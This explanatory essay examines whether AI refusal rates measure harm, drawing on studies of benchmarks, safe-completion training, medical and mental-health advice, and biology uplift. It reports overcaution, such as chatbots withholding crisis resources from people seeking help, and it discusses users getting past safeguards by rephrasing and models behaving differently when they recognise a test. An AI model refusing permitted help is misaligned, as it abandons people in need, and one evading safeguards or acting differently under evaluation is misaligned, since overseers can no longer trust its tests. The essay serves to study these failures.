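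A sudden change in a refusal rate is a good reason to read the responses and check whether the model has started giving dangerous answers or still refuses but no longer apologises.

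## Whether more refusals mean less harmful advice

Refusing more requests doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of harmful advice a model gives. A refusal prevents harm only if the answer would have been dangerous, the user would have acted on it, and the user wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. Much of the bad advice chatbots give is in reply to ordinary questions, such as what to do about a headache, which few people would want a model to refuse. Refusals make most sense for rare requests with severe consequences, though the evidence that they work in those cases is mostly indirect.

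### What else determines harm

One way to estimate the harm that a model's answers add is to multiply five quantities:

added harm = requests × share that get a harmful answer × share of those answers that users act on × damage each time × share of the damage that would not have happened anyway

A refusal rate affects only the second quantity, and it only sets an upper limit on it.

A large rise in a chatbot's refusal rate can prevent less harm than a small one, because the rate counts every refusal equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one month a chatbot gets 10,000 requests for ways to cheat a parking meter and 10 requests for help with poisoning someone. It answers half of the parking requests and one of the poisoning requests. Refusing every parking request would raise its refusal rate from 50% to almost 100%, but would only save the city a little money. Refusing the remaining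 poisoning request might save a life, yet it would raise the rate by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

Few benchmarks take account of such differences. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify their levels with something like an industry standard or earlier research. About two-thirds of the 210 test single exchanges, although people often get advice over a whole conversation. The reviewers classified the benchmarks by hand and treat the counts as approximate, but the general pattern is clear.

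### Weighting refusal rates by what people ask

Yu and colleagues propose a partial remedy, which is to weight each refusal rate by how often the request occurs in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024. They take the refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and the request frequencies from WildChat, the collection of real conversations that supplied most of Kireyev's data.

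| Type of content | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Unrefused requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The refusal rates differ by 17 percentage points at most, but the last column differs by a factor of about 1,000.

In the paper's main text, this table mistakenly swaps the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content, which makes violence look like the bigger problem. With those refusal rates, the formula would give about 0.0015 for violence and 0.0090 for sexual content, but the main text prints 0.0115 and 0.0012. An appendix covering 20 models has the rates the other way round, and the table above uses its figures because they fit the formula.

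The formula improves on a bare refusal rate, but it covers only the first two of the five quantities, and the second only roughly. It counts every unrefused request as harmful, which the chemistry tests in the previous section showed can be badly wrong. It also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as test prompts on the same subject, though the real ones may be much milder. It leaves out severity, even though eleven bad answers about self-harm could easily do more damage than 11,500 pieces of erotica, many of which probably hurt nobody.

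A second calculation by Yu and colleagues does include severity, estimating what copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users. They multiply 3.65 million messages a year by the roughly 1% that resemble jailbreaks, a 0.6% failure rate, a 0.2% chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit, and a typical court award of $31,591. The result is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000. The estimate is very rough because they had no figure for copyright jailbreaks, so the 1% covers jailbreaks of every kind.

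It may also be too low, because the average award can be much higher than the typical one. US copyright awards vary so much that an award two standard deviations above the typical one (on a logarithmic scale) is about $2.9 million. If awards follow a log-normal distribution, a few huge awards raise the average to about 13 times the typical award. Any estimate of harm has the same problem if most failures are trivial and a few are terrible.

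The amount of harmful advice also depends on how many people use a model. Yu and colleagues tested how models respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave responses below the "good" standard 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the researchers assumed that ChatGPT reaches 59% of teenagers and Claude 3%.

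Since ChatGPT's assumed reach is about 20 times Claude's but its burden is only 14 times as large, the estimate implies that Claude Sonnet 5 did somewhat worse per conversation on this measure. A health official deciding which company to call first should probably look at the total burden, but a parent choosing a chatbot should look at the figure per conversation.

### Making answers safer instead of refusing more

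Developers can also reduce harm by changing what a model says when it does answer. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 with safe-completion training, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI had trained earlier models to either answer or refuse each request, and their decisions depended heavily on how the request sounded. In one example, the model o3 gave full instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a reworded request for the same information that sounded more dangerous.

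Safe-completion training concentrates on the response instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it generates many responses and the training makes those with high rewards more likely. The reward is:

reward = helpfulness × safety

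Other models score helpfulness and safety from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a safer way to reach the user's goal. Safety is 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's policy and somewhere in between for a borderline one. For a question about how thieves steal cars, the scores might look like this (they are invented):

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
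| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with tips on protecting a car | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Overview of well-known methods | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| The same overview with a little too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

A dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets very little, so the training favours answers in between. But the last row has the highest reward. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible while strictly following the safety policy. Multiplying the two scores doesn't quite achieve this, because a large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh a small violation.

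They tested the method on two pairs of models. One pair was two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, and the other was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways. The prompts were about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, and another model graded the responses. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests with an unclear purpose and by 10 points on malicious ones. In the experimental pair, the new training improved safety on requests with an unclear purpose and left it about the same on the others, with a small decline on malicious requests about illicit activities. Safe responses became more helpful in both pairs.

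Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared responses to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour:

| | Safe responses, older training | Safe responses, new training | Older judged more helpful | Newer judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

GPT-5's remaining mistakes were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons and similar risks, the grading model rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe responses to these prompts overall, so the lower share must reflect fewer serious mistakes, not just more minor ones.

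The main results include no refusal rates, so it is less certain how refusals changed. In the pyrotechnics example, GPT-5 declined to give the details that o3 had supplied, and a phrase search would probably count its reply as a refusal even though it also offered safety standards and other help. But a bare refusal gets the lowest possible helpfulness score, and on malicious requests the average helpfulness score in the experimental pair rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. That would be very hard to achieve by refusing more bluntly or more often. The study is therefore good evidence that a developer can reduce harmful content without a general increase in refusals.

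That evidence comes from OpenAI, which developed GPT-5, chose the prompts and ran the grading models. OpenAI had also changed its policy on illicit behaviour from judging whether the user wanted instructions for wrongdoing to judging whether the response would meaningfully help with it. If the grading models applied the new policy, that may have favoured GPT-5. The human reviewers' ratings don't have this problem, but reviewers without specialist training may miss a dangerous technical detail. The researchers didn't test whether a patient user could assemble a dangerous plan from several harmless-looking partial answers.

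### Advice that is safe for some people

The safety of advice can also depend on who gets it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) put ordinary questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had o3 rate the safety of each response twice on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a user with a specific profile. People with experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote the profiles, which described users ranging from comfortable to highly vulnerable. A highly vulnerable user might be chronically ill, isolated and in debt.

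When scored without a user profile, the responses got about 5 ("safe"). The same responses scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users, on both health and money and for all three models. For moderately vulnerable users, scores fell to about 4 on health but hardly changed on money. For the least vulnerable users, they stayed at 5 or rose towards 6.

Users might protect themselves by mentioning their circumstances, so Kempermann and colleagues added as many as five facts about the user to each question. This raised the scores for highly vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score for a generic user. Using the facts that professionals considered most relevant, rather than those that users said they would be most likely to mention, made no significant difference. On health questions, the two lists shared 4.5 of their top five facts on average.

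The size of the gap is uncertain, because the researchers didn't check o3's ratings against those of human experts. Reading about someone's debts and illnesses may also have led o3 to give lower scores to any advice that person received. But scores for advice to the least vulnerable users didn't fall, so o3 wasn't marking down every response that came with a profile.

A refusal rate can't measure this kind of harm, because the harm depends on who is asking. The answer about ibuprofen may be fine for most people with high blood pressure but harmful to the woman in the example if she also has kidney disease. If the chatbot refused all such questions, it would protect her but withhold the answer from everyone it would have helped. It would do better to ask whether she has kidney disease before answering.

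### When people use medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what people do with a chatbot's medical advice. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having a described set of symptoms at home, name the conditions they thought relevant, and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group could use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

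On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using models, and had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition.

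Information got lost in both directions. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out important details. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations. Even when they did, users often failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The users' final lists were 38.7% correct, hardly better than random picks from those suggestions. This fits the earlier experiments, in which people could barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

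The control group in Bean and colleagues' study gives a rough idea of how refusals would have affected users, although the study didn't measure refusals or vary the models' safeguards. If the chatbots had refused, many users would presumably have gone to a search engine or the health service's website. On average, they would have made equally good decisions and understood their symptoms slightly better. Refusing would therefore have done little harm in this setting and might have done some good.

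That doesn't make refusal the best policy. The models had more relevant knowledge than their users, so people using a chatbot that asked better questions and gave one clear recommendation might do better than both groups. The experiment also took place in 2024, with models that are now old. Some people who get a refusal will give up instead of looking elsewhere, and looking elsewhere may be less useful in a country without a good free health website.

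The most alarming result involved no refusals, so a test that counts them would have missed it. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither had asked for anything a model should refuse.

Replacing the participants with language models playing patients didn't reproduce the problem either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would struggle with. Testers who rely on simulated users may conclude that a medical chatbot is much safer than it is.

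### When people in distress ask for help

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania (The Star, 2025) and about 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (Denver7). That is about 700 and 1,500 people per million weekly users. These figures indicate how often users may need help, which a refusal rate does not measure.

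OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after consulting more than 170 mental-health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that responses falling short of the company's desired behaviour became 65 to 80% less common. The desired behaviour was to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards professional care, none of which requires a refusal.

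The measured improvement depends on who judged the model and what they compared it with. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of responses following OpenAI's rules rose in tests from 27% to 92% for psychosis and from 77% to 91% for suicide. Those figures imply that bad responses fell by 89% and 61%, so the range of 65 to 80% must come at least partly from other data. The Star reported that experts found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older one. All of these figures point to a real improvement in responses, but they don't measure how many people felt better, sought help or hurt themselves.

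Too much caution can also hurt people in distress. In a study led by researchers at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, ChatGPT often didn't directly answer low-risk questions, such as a request for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. When the chatbots in the study didn't answer, they usually gave a generic suggestion to talk to a friend or a professional, PsyPost reports. A person who asks for a list of resources is already trying to get help, so not answering misses a good chance to provide it.

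A chatbot can also withdraw without refusing outright. Sentio, which researches chatbots and mental health, describes a study in which a model became less engaged as users disclosed more suicide risk. In its first reply, the model acknowledged the risk about 85% of the time when users mentioned past self-injury, but about 27% when they mentioned past suicidal thoughts. It named a specific resource, such as a crisis line, in only 41% of responses. Sentio suggests users may experience this withdrawal as rejection, especially if they turned to a chatbot to avoid stigma.

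That suggestion is plausible, and some users have described feeling abandoned when a safety message cut off an emotional conversation. But nobody seems to have followed people whose requests a model declined and compared them with similar people who got an answer. The evidence shows that models withhold harmless help from people in distress, but it doesn't measure how much harm this does. Researchers could start with Kireyev's method of matching nearly identical requests, if they had an ethical way to find out what happened to the users afterwards.

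### Rare requests with severe consequences

Refusals are easiest to defend when a single successful attack could kill many people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten people a year seriously seek a model's help with an attack that would kill 10,000. The model's help would raise each person's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, and refusals prevent half of them from getting it. On average, the refusals would save 10 × 0.5 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 50 lives a year.

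Yet in this example the refusals prevent only one attack every 200 years, so nobody could confirm the benefit by counting attacks. A decade without an attack would be weak evidence about whether the refusals were working or unnecessary. The refusals would also cause fairly little inconvenience if they covered only requests that few people have a good reason to make. A developer can reasonably refuse such requests without proof that refusing works, as long as models would otherwise give attackers real help.

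Evidence is mixed on how much language models help novices with potentially dangerous biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people without biology expertise difficult questions relevant to biological weapons and similar risks. Those with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts who used the internet but no models on three of the four tests that had expert results.

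Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used a harder test than a set of questions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with or without models. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted tasks that represent steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

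The trial ran without the safety classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous content. It therefore measured roughly how much help the classifiers would have had to block, not whether safeguards prevent harm. Blocking a model can prevent harm only if the model would otherwise have helped.

But the trial was too small to show that the models added nothing. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models succeeded somewhat more often at growing cells (68.8%, against 55.3% of those without) and got further through most of the steps. When Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks, they estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is wide enough that models could hinder people or help them to a worrying degree.

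Both studies used models from mid-2025, and newer ones probably help more. The difference between the two results also suggests that novices are currently limited by practical judgement, such as knowing whether cells look healthy, where models help less than they do with knowledge. In the laboratory, models also often suggested wrong DNA sequences, and novices couldn't recognise the errors. These limits come from the difficulty of the work rather than from refusals, and better models could weaken them.

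Refusals also have to work against people who try to get around them, and the evidence on this isn't encouraging. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards. The participants were novices in biology, but some had experience testing or prompting models, including expert red teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses. People without that experience might have had more trouble. Even so, refusing dangerous requests may be a sound policy that the safeguards of 2025 didn't enforce well.

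A high refusal rate on single prompts can hide how often repeated attempts succeed. If a model refuses 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who rephrases a request 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one answer. But if they need ten different answers and give up on each after 100 attempts, their chance of getting all ten is only about 1%. So refusals could seriously hinder a long project even if they do little to stop someone with a single question. However, a trick that works once will probably work again, so the attempts aren't really independent, and a skilled attacker's chance of getting all ten answers could be much higher than 1%.

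### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Test prompts often ask for something dangerous in one blunt sentence, without the context a real user would give, and a model may recognise such prompts and refuse more readily. If it refuses 99% of harmful requests in recognisable tests and 90% in real conversations, the tests will underestimate the number of unrefused requests by a factor of ten. Tests could also overestimate that number if a model treats an artificial scenario as fiction and answers more freely. Testers can reduce the problem by using prompts from real conversations, as Yuan and colleagues did, and by checking whether refusal rates in tests match those in samples of live traffic.
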